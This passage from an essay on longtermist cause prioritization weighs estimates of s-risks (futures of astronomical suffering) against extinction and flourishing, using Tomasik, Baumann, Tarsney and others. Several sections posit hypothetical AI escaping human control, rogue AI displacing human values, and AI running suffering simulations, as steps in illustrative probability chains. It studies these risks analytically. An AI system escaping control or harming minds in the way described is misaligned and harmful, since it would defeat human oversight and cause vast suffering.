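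This isn't quite the probability of an s-risk, even assuming that settlement happens. Settlement from Earth could prevent suffering if aliens would otherwise have settled the same region and behaved worse. In Tomasik's example, aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering and people acting on human values would cause 0.5. But there is an even chance that competition or a rogue AI displaces human values, and then settlement from Earth also causes 1 unit. Settlement from Earth therefore causes 0.75 units on average, which reduces the expected total only if the probability that aliens would otherwise have come is above 75%. Tomasik thinks a probability that high is hard to defend. Even if settlement does reduce the total, the suffering it causes could still be an s-risk.

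On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives 72% for the same claim and 50% for the claim that intelligence from Earth will colonize the entire galaxy. If the 72% also applies to colonizing the galaxy, multiplying the two gives 36%. He describes most of the numbers he lists there as quick intuitive guesses.

Pablo Stafforini's answers to the same questions show how much the wording matters. Tomasik originally asked whether settlement would cause "net suffering", which Stafforini took to mean more suffering than happiness. He gave that a 1% chance, but gave a 99% chance that settlement would increase the amount of suffering. He also gave a 10% chance of colonizing the galaxy. The same multiplication gives about a 0.1% chance of a galaxy with more suffering than happiness and a 9.9% chance of one with more suffering than before. Tomasik later reworded the question.

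| Source | What is estimated | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, 2011–2019 | Settlement causes more suffering than it prevents, if it happens | about 70% | judgement after comparing scenarios |
| Christiano, 2017 | S-risks, perhaps only the worst, compared with existential risks | about 100 times less likely | guess |
| Daniel, 2017 | Severe suffering on a cosmic scale, compared with extinction from AI | "not much more unlikely" | argument from shared technologies |
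| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Futures worse than extinction, compared with extinction | "much lower" | guess |
| DiGiovanni | The worst s-risks, compared with extinction | much less likely | judgement |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | Any s-risk | too high to neglect | argument, with no figure |

The estimates from Christiano, 80,000 Hours and DiGiovanni are the easiest to compare, because all three seem to compare very bad outcomes with extinction or something close to it. In all three, the very bad outcomes are much less likely. This agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would give, because people in such a small field read and talk to each other. Aird gives the same warning about estimates of existential risk.

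He also points out that people who estimate these risks tend to be unusually worried about them. Tomasik, for example, says that about 90% of his altruistic concern goes to preventing extreme suffering. That focus could make his forecasts both better informed and more pessimistic. People who have already chosen to work on extinction may be biased in the other direction.

Surveys haven't produced a probability for an s-risk either. Caviola and Saad's question about the overall welfare of digital minds comes closest.

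Suppose someone's chain of steps gives 2.6%, as the invented example of digital workers did. If they are using the historical definition, their figure is lower than those implied by Tomasik's and Stafforini's guesses, which isn't surprising because it covers only one route. If they mean a future worse than extinction, their figure is 26 times the 0.1% that we get from Christiano's ratio and Ord's estimate. In that case, they would need to explain what they know that Christiano didn't, or check whether they estimated the milder outcome instead.

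### What factory farming, slavery and nature can show

Precedents offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's guess. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that s-risks would be new in scale but have familiar causes. Each of Baumann's three types has a precedent. Tyrants and terrorists cause suffering on purpose. Factory farming and much of the brutality of war come mostly from expedience and indifference. Starvation, predation and disease occur in nature without anyone causing them.

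This is a good answer to critics who think mass suffering would require very strange motives. It also counts against the hope that more intelligent agents will automatically be kinder. Tomasik observes that many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

But the precedents mostly concern one step, whether those in power permit the suffering. The worked chain gave that step a probability of 40%. If the precedents made us certain of it, the total would rise from 2.6% to 6.5%. For the critic who gave the step 5%, the total would rise from 0.3% to the same 6.5%. To keep the lower figure, that critic needs a reason to think settlers would treat powerless beings far better than people have so far. Precedents for this step can't raise the total above 6.5%, because factory farming isn't evidence about whether machines can suffer or whether anyone will settle space.

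The precedents don't establish the scale either. The number of land animals killed for meat rose about sevenfold between 1970 and 2020, or roughly 4% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take almost 180 years, and Earth has no room for a thousand times as many farms. On this point, the Center argues that mass suffering would grow if the old causes both persist and reach many more beings. The second condition depends on the same technology and population growth that the chain already includes.

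DiGiovanni makes a somewhat stronger case from history. The Industrial Revolution made people richer but also led to factory farming, which he thinks may account for a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. That seems doubtful if we count wild animals, which have lived in enormous numbers for hundreds of millions of years. But his example shows that technology can improve life for those who control it while making it much worse for others.

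The precedents give mixed evidence about whether suffering persists. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and then governments made it illegal almost everywhere within about two centuries. Wild animals have suffered for far longer, but until recently nobody could even consider helping them. Factory farming has kept growing for decades even though critics have publicized the conditions.

Totalitarian states have been less durable. None has yet lasted a century, partly because they have had rivals. The economist Bryan Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if only one country is left. On his view, the short lives of past totalitarian states are poor evidence of how long one would last with no outside power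 to defeat it.

People also picked these precedents as examples because they were terrible. A fair test would include cases where new power reduced suffering, as anaesthesia did, and where people gained control over others and treated them decently. The three precedents show that mass suffering can happen, but we would need the full list of cases to say how often it does.

Moral progress is the best-known reason to expect the future to be better. Even Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, gives a 60% chance that by 2100 most people, if humans still exist, will regard factory farming as a great evil of the past, but only a 15% chance that wild-animal suffering will be a mainstream moral issue by then. If he is right, people will probably correct the harm they cause most directly long before they worry about harm they merely allow, which is more encouraging for digital workers than for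 wildlife on other planets.

Suffering can also end because something cheaper replaces the practice that causes it. Tractors replaced most working horses in rich countries without much change in how people felt about horses. Meat grown from cells could replace factory farms if it became cheap enough, and programs that feel nothing could replace digital workers that suffer.

Substitutes would help less with simulations. Tomasik imagines hostile AI systems that plan a war by simulating huge numbers of possible battles, and a cruder simulation might be less accurate. He expects future planners to have better methods than today's but still to need some simulations. Substitutes also wouldn't satisfy a ruler who wants enemies to suffer.

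80,000 Hours argues that agents seek happiness and avoid suffering, but this assumes that such agents will still be in charge. Tomasik describes a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which competition replaces beings who value fun, leisure and relationships with others that are simply better at competing. Those in power might then not care about happiness. Bostrom thought only a single authority able to control the competition could prevent this outcome. But a single authority would have no rivals, and rivals have helped to end tyrannies in the past.

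So the precedents make it hard to defend a very low probability that powerful agents will permit suffering. They give less support to a high probability that the suffering will last, and almost no support to any particular view about whether it will become astronomical.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Estimates of s-risks are forecasts about centuries or more, and there is little evidence that anyone can make such forecasts well. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence about forecasts covering ten years or longer and found that the historical record could settle very little. The forecasts were often too vague to score, rarely included probabilities, and answered questions whose difficulty was hard to judge afterwards. Nobody had properly tested long-range forecasting, so his findings don't show that it fails.

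*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Philip Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) uses better data. It scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help over decades on some subjects, but we can't assume it does on a new one. Nuclear proliferation and national borders also change slowly and have many past cases to learn from, unlike the treatment of digital minds.

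The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. The median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median specialist gave it 6%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. When the institute scored the first results in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. People's accuracy on these early questions also had little correlation with their estimates of extinction risk, so the results couldn't show which group to trust.

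None of this lets us trust an s-risk estimate because of who made it, whether it is Tomasik's implied 36% or a critic's one in a million. The critic's accuracy at such low probabilities is also harder to test. A few hundred scored forecasts could show whether someone's 10% predictions come true about 10% of the time, but no realistic number could do this for one-in-a-million predictions. A very low probability can still be reasonable if it has another basis. For example, we can calculate a lottery ticket's chance of winning by counting the tickets, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how future agents will treat the minds in their power.

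The lack of a track record doesn't make a moderate estimate correct either. If a defender says 5% only because it sounds cautious, the forecasting studies support that number no more than they support 0.5%.

Aird nevertheless thinks rough numbers are probably better than words like "plausible". When 80,000 Hours calls a probability "very low", some readers may think of 1% and others of one in a million, which could lead them to quite different decisions. With a number, people can at least find out that they disagree.

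Forecasters could also start to build a record by answering questions about single steps that resolve sooner. Nobody can score Tomasik's guesses about farming and wild animals until 2100. But forecasts about whether a large country will ban cages for hens, or give AI systems any legal protection, could be scored in five or ten years.

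## Using the result to compare priorities

Even a rough estimate of an s-risk can help someone choose between projects. How much the estimate matters depends on the alternative project, because some steps toward an s-risk are also steps toward futures that people want to bring about.

### Steps that cancel

Suppose somebody is deciding whether to work against s-risks or for a vast, flourishing civilization. That civilization would also have to survive and settle space, and most of its members would probably be digital minds. Say, for illustration, that these shared steps have a 10% chance of all happening, and that if they do, an s-risk has a 2% chance and flourishing has a 50% chance. The overall chances are then 0.2% and 5%, a ratio of 1 to 25. If the shared steps have only a 1% chance, the overall chances fall to 0.02% and 0.5%, but the ratio stays the same.

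So the argument that space settlement is very unlikely gives this person no reason to prefer the flourishing future, because it counts equally against both projects.

A step cancels only if both outcomes need it. Suppose the 10% combines a 25% chance that we survive and settle space with a 40% chance that digital minds then exist. If biological people could flourish in space without digital minds, the chance of flourishing would be half of 25%, or 12.5%. If the s-risk still needed digital minds, the ratio of s-risk to flourishing would be about 1 to 63.

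Nothing cancels when the alternative is to relieve suffering today, such as that of caged hens. The hens already exist, so the 10% counts in full. Lowering it to 1% would make the case for working on s-risks a tenth as strong, without changing the case for helping the hens. The critic's list of speculative steps is therefore a stronger objection for someone who wants to help existing people and animals than for someone who hopes to fill the galaxy with happy minds.

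The value of preventing extinction depends only partly on the shared steps. It would save the people now alive whether or not those steps happen, but future generations would be vast in number only if all the steps happen. Preventing extinction also makes the shared steps more likely. If better protection against pandemics raised their combined chance from 10% to 11%, the chance of flourishing would rise by 0.5 percentage points and the chance of an s-risk by 0.02. Leaving aside the lives saved now, anyone who considers the s-risk more than 25 times as bad as the flourishing is good would think that protection did more harm than good.

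### Is an s-risk nearly as likely as extinction from AI?

Daniel's claim that s-risks aren't much less likely than extinction caused by AI also relies on steps the two scenarios share. People who worry about AI causing extinction already expect superintelligent AI, so artificial sentience is the only other technology he needs them to accept. He says most current views in the philosophy of mind allow for it in principle, and researchers have published a roadmap for one version, the emulation of a brain on a computer. Writers on AI risk had already discussed "mindcrime", the harm an AI might do to minds inside its own computations.

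The parity is only partial, because extinction needs neither space settlement nor digital minds that suffer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a superintelligent AI escapes human control, and an 80% chance that such an AI kills everyone. To cause an s-risk, it might have to settle space (70%), run minds that can suffer (40%) and make them suffer on an enormous scale (10%). These invented figures give extinction an 8% chance and the s-risk a 0.28% chance. Both include the 10% chance of escape, so extinction is about 29 times as likely only because of the later steps.

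A defender can narrow the gap by adding s-risks that don't require AI to escape control, such as a cruel ruler with an obedient AI. If those have another 0.3% chance, extinction is only about 14 times as likely. Daniel is also right that someone who already takes superintelligent AI seriously can't call an extra step like space settlement absurd. But we can accept that a technology is possible without knowing how likely anyone is to use it in a way that causes suffering.

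Parity can also lower the estimate. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century. Doubts about that risk could therefore make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. The same doubts apply to any case for s-risks that is based on the case for AI extinction. If the 10% falls to 5%, both risks from uncontrolled AI halve, but the risk from the cruel ruler doesn't.

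### From the outcome to the action

Daniel accepts that working on s-risks would make no sense if nobody could reduce them, however likely they were. The probability of an outcome is separate from the chance that an action changes it.

Suppose that, given the shared steps, one project cuts the chance of an s-risk from 2% to 1% and another raises the chance of flourishing from 50% to 51%. Each changes the overall probability by 0.1 percentage points, so the 1-to-25 ratio doesn't help us choose between them. The low starting figure only limits the possible reduction to two percentage points, given the shared steps. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) likewise prefers to compare how much suffering extra resources could prevent with how much happiness they could create, rather than how much of each the future will contain.

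Between an action and its effect there is a second chain:

- Someone has to find a lever, meaning something that people can change now and that affects the outcome. Daniel gives a toy example, an AI built to shut down after 1,000 years. This would do little to prevent extinction but would stop a long-lasting s-risk.
- The project has to move the lever, and achieve something that other people wouldn't have done anyway.
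- The effect has to last until it matters, perhaps for centuries.
- The effect has to be in the right direction.

The last step differs from the others because a project that moves its lever the wrong way does harm, while one that fails to move it has no effect. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of reducing the risk and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The harm cancels most of the good, so the expected benefit is 2% of the full effect, and at 50% it would be zero.

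In an invented example, a project has a 30% chance of finding something that affects an s-risk, a 10% chance of changing it, a 10% chance that the effect lasts and a 60% chance that the effect goes in the right direction. The last step counts as 20%, because the 40% chance of making the risk worse has to be subtracted. The four steps then multiply to 0.06%, whereas using 60% would give 0.18%. If the effect would change a 0.2% s-risk by a tenth, the project lowers the probability by about one in eight million on average. A project can therefore have a very small expected effect even when the outcome has a 1 in 500 chance, which few people would call negligible.

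This makes the second chain the stronger form of the critique. A critic can grant that digital minds will suffer, that settlement is likely and that factory farming is a fair precedent, and still doubt that anyone alive today can do much about that suffering. History has many examples of mass suffering, but hardly any of people who set out to prevent a harm centuries away and demonstrably succeeded.

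The warnings about multiplication also apply to the second chain. Someone who has found a real lever probably understands the mechanism, which makes them more likely to push in the right direction, and there may be several levers. The chain isn't specific to s-risks either. A project to help a distant civilization flourish also needs a lever and a lasting effect, so much of the chain cancels out when both projects aim at the far future.

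| Alternative to working on s-risks | Steps to the outcome | Steps from action to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Making a vast future flourish | mostly cancel | mostly cancel |
| Preventing extinction for the sake of future generations | mostly cancel | partly cancel |
| Preventing extinction for the sake of people alive now | count in full | partly cancel |
| Relieving suffering today | count in full | count nearly in full |

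DiGiovanni suggests that preventing s-risks from AI may require solving only part of the problem of controlling AI, for example making conflicts between AI systems less destructive. Bringing the risk of losing control close to zero could be much harder. If he is right, s-risks could be many times less likely than extinction and still offer comparable opportunities to reduce the risk.

### Tomasik on short-term and far-future suffering

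In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares two charities. The Humane Slaughter Association tries to make slaughter less painful for millions of animals. The Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), which he helped create, studied how to influence the far future.

He begins with the simple argument for the research institute. The far future may hold the equivalent of 10³⁸ people living for 10¹⁰ years, or 10⁴⁸ years of life. If the institute is just 1% better than the slaughter charity at improving that future, the difference is 10⁴⁶. He multiplies this by a "small multiplier" to allow for everything that could stop today's efforts from having an effect. The slaughter charity helps perhaps billions of animals (about 10⁹) in the short term, so the institute has the higher expected value as long as the multiplier is above roughly 10⁻³⁷.

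The multiplier includes parts of both chains. There may be no far future, or few minds in it that can suffer. Random events or evolution may undo any change we make, future people may prevent most of the avoidable suffering without our help, and we may not know which actions would reduce suffering. Few people would confidently put the multiplier below 10⁻³⁷, so on this calculation hardly any doubt about s-risks would matter.

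Tomasik doesn't trust the calculation that far. All charities have side effects on the distant future, which he calls flow-through effects. Making slaughter more humane might help people take animal suffering seriously, which could eventually benefit digital minds. He concludes that far-future charities probably aren't even thousands of times better than short-term ones. He also thinks the chance of accidentally making the far future worse is often "uncomfortably close to 50%".

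Baumann adds that a bigger future may give each person less influence over it. If 10²⁰ people shape the outcome and each has an equal share, the stakes are 10²⁰ times as large but each person's influence is 10²⁰ times smaller, so the two cancel. He doesn't think the shares are equal, because we can influence our successors and they can't influence us. In his supplement to Tomasik's essay, *Should altruists prioritize the far future*, he puts 92% of expected suffering more than 1,000 years away. He estimates that the far future accounts for 90% of the difference a typical altruistic project makes. That nine-to-one ratio is far smaller than the margin in the simple calculation. It isn't even smaller partly because short-term suffering can also be hard to reduce. For example, hardly anyone can predict how a policy will affect wild fish or insects.

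These figures are personal judgements, but they come from someone who works on s-risks, and they weaken the most extreme claims for that work. A tenfold cut in the probability of the shared steps could change which project looks better at a ratio of nine to one, but not at 10³⁷ to one.

Tomasik gives at least about 40% of his resources to short-term work because he feels a strong need to do something about torture-level suffering that is happening now, not because his estimates imply that share. He thinks work on the far future probably has higher expected value, and he prefers to admit the role of this feeling rather than adjust his beliefs about the future to fit it.

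### How long would an effect last?

Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, examines the step about lasting effects. He imagines events that wipe out the difference a project made. If a campaign prevents extinction this century and an unrelated disaster kills everyone in the next millennium, the campaign's effect ends there. Suppose such events occur at a constant yearly rate r. The chance that an effect survives for t years is then

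P(effect survives t years) = e^(−rt)

A constant rate keeps the model simple. It is also meant to err against longtermism, as are Tarsney's assumptions about the speed of interstellar travel and the number of future lives, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper.

He uses two models. In the steady-state model, civilization stays roughly as it is on Earth. In the cubic growth model, it eventually spreads to other stars, and the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, like an expanding ball. In a simplified version, the expected total is proportional to 1/r if the value at stake each year is constant, and to 1/r⁴ if that value grows with t³. Cutting the rate r from 2% to 0.2% a year then makes the effect 10 times as valuable in the first case and 10,000 times as valuable in the second.

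Growth also lets unlikely possibilities dominate the expected value. Suppose you are 99% sure that these events happen every 50 years on average, but you allow a 1% chance that they happen only every 5,000 years. With cubic growth, the 1% possibility contributes about a million times as much expected value as the 99% one. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if we simply maximize expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous value.

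*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a related estimate that we can use as a rough guide to the rate: the yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help us judge a policy. Forecasts from a tournament on existential risk imply about 0.2%, which means an even chance of such a change within 350 years. The paper raises this to 2% because the forecasts cover only catastrophes and explosive economic growth. At 2%, there is an even chance of such a change within about 34 years, and the chance of going 1,000 years without one is around one in 600 million. A project's effect could outlast the change, but nobody could predict whether it would still be good.

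These models suit extinction better than s-risks, because extinction is hard to reverse, while people might overthrow a cruel regime or change a careless policy. In the forum discussion *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, one reader said the model made him think existential risks other than extinction should have slightly less priority than he had believed.

DiGiovanni's answer is to look for persistent states, which the world could enter soon and would then hardly ever leave. If an AI fixes its goals permanently, the yearly rate of change after that may be very low, so a project that influences those goals would only need to predict its effects until they are fixed. But the state the project leads to has to be stable, as well as the one it prevents. If a project keeps the world out of a permanently bad state but leaves it in an unstable one, the world could still fall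 into the bad state a century later. Much of the case for acting on s-risks now depends on whether this century could lock in a better state as well as a worse one.

Baumann suggests the less ambitious approach of improving the state of civilization one or two centuries from now and hoping that the benefits continue. This requires less foresight, but it relies on later generations to do the rest.

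### Acting on risk factors

Baumann also has a way to avoid relying on one scenario. In a list of risk factors published with the Center on Long-Term Risk, he names four conditions that could make many different s-risks more likely or more severe: advanced technology, a lack of efforts to prevent s-risks, weak security against people who want to do harm, and polarization between groups with very different values. He borrows the idea from disaster prevention, where bad government, for example, makes earthquakes deadlier without causing them.

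A project that reduces polarization could help whether the danger turns out to be a war between AI systems, a vengeful ruler or indifference to digital workers. Its value doesn't depend on the details of any one scenario being right, so the objection that these scenarios require too many unlikely steps applies less to it.

Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors is more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a healthy society can partly make up for a single weakness. For example, if the risk grew with the square of the number of factors, four factors would give 16 units of risk and three would give nine. Going from four factors to three would then reduce the risk by seven units, while going from one to none would reduce it by one.

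This approach lacks a clear link to the outcome. Nobody knows how much a given drop in polarization would lower the chance of an s-risk, and Baumann leaves open how likely each factor is and how best to reduce it. So we can't easily compare the benefit with that of buying better cages for hens. Many people already work to reduce polarization for other reasons, as DiGiovanni notes, so extra help may achieve less than it would on a neglected problem.

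It can also be unclear whether an intervention would reduce suffering or increase it. Baumann worries that better defences could backfire, because a group with very strong ones could torture its own subjects without fear of outsiders. Wider compassion would reduce accidental suffering but might increase deliberate harm, perhaps because a threat to harm simulated people works only on someone who cares about them. DiGiovanni finds similar problems with more targeted work. Giving AI the goals that people intend could prevent an uncontrolled system from running simulations that contain suffering, but it could also help a sadist or produce a near miss.

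Some people conclude that we have no idea which actions will improve the distant future, a view called cluelessness. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding doubts this view but argues that people who accept it can still try to reduce suffering by cultivating virtues. They can follow this approach without forecasting the distant future, but they can't use it to determine whether one project will prevent more suffering than another a thousand years from now. The case for s-risk work usually relies on that comparison.

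### Who bears the risk?

*Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) adds questions from the ethics of risk to the comparisons of probabilities and amounts made so far, such as who faces the danger, who benefits and whether anyone consented. Suppose a driver speeds past pedestrians to get an injured person to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain. The small extra danger to the pedestrians seems acceptable, but it wouldn't seem so if the driver were speeding only to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

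Knutsson thinks large-scale settlement for the sake of future happiness resembles the second case. Most victims of a terrible future would not be the people who would have been happy in a good one, so the chance of happiness doesn't compensate them. He concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least don't increase it. In the example where survival adds 0.5 points to the probability of flourishing and 0.02 points to the probability of an s-risk, he could object even though the first increase is 25 times as large as the second.

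Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, though he says his analysis doesn't simply apply that view. Readers who think a happy life is a great good for the person who lives it will find the comparison with the speeding driver less convincing. A strict ban on any increase in s-risk would also rule out nearly everything that helps civilization survive, including much ordinary medicine. Knutsson avoids this by asking for a strong justification instead of forbidding all risk, but he doesn't say how small an increase has to be before it stops mattering.

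He is less critical of efforts to relieve suffering today. Treating an older person's joint pain, for example, creates hardly any risk for anyone. He expects the main moral objection to s-risk work to be that the same effort could have done good elsewhere, so he looks for projects that both relieve suffering now and reduce s-risks. One is to help the victims of a war of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences, which may discourage later wars. The idea is attractive, but it still needs evidence that the aid deters aggressors and doesn't prolong the fighting.

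### What "negligible" could mean

In the critique's last two premises, "negligible" could mean that the probability is below a fixed cut-off, such as one in a million. The steps shared by both outcomes then no longer cancel out of the comparison. Suppose the chance of those steps is one in 100,000 instead of 10%. Flourishing then has a chance of 5 in a million, and an s-risk has a chance of 0.2 in a million. The cut-off excludes the s-risk and keeps flourishing, although flourishing is still 25 times as likely as the s-risk, just as it was at 10%.

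When people comparing s-risks with extinction call s-risks too unlikely, they often seem to mean only that s-risks are much less likely than extinction. That doesn't settle which deserves more attention. DiGiovanni asks instead whether the worst outcomes are so unlikely as to be "practically irrelevant", meaning that they contribute little to expected suffering. The answer depends on their scale as well as their probability.

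The most useful test for choosing priorities is whether the decision would change if we set the risk to zero. A donor choosing between malaria nets and cleaner water can probably ignore the 0.2% risk from the first example, since neither project has much predictable effect on s-risks. A donor choosing between malaria nets and research on conflict between AI systems can't ignore it, because s-risks may be the main reason to fund the research. That donor could still choose the nets because the research seems unlikely to change anything, but the risk itself would still be 0.2%.
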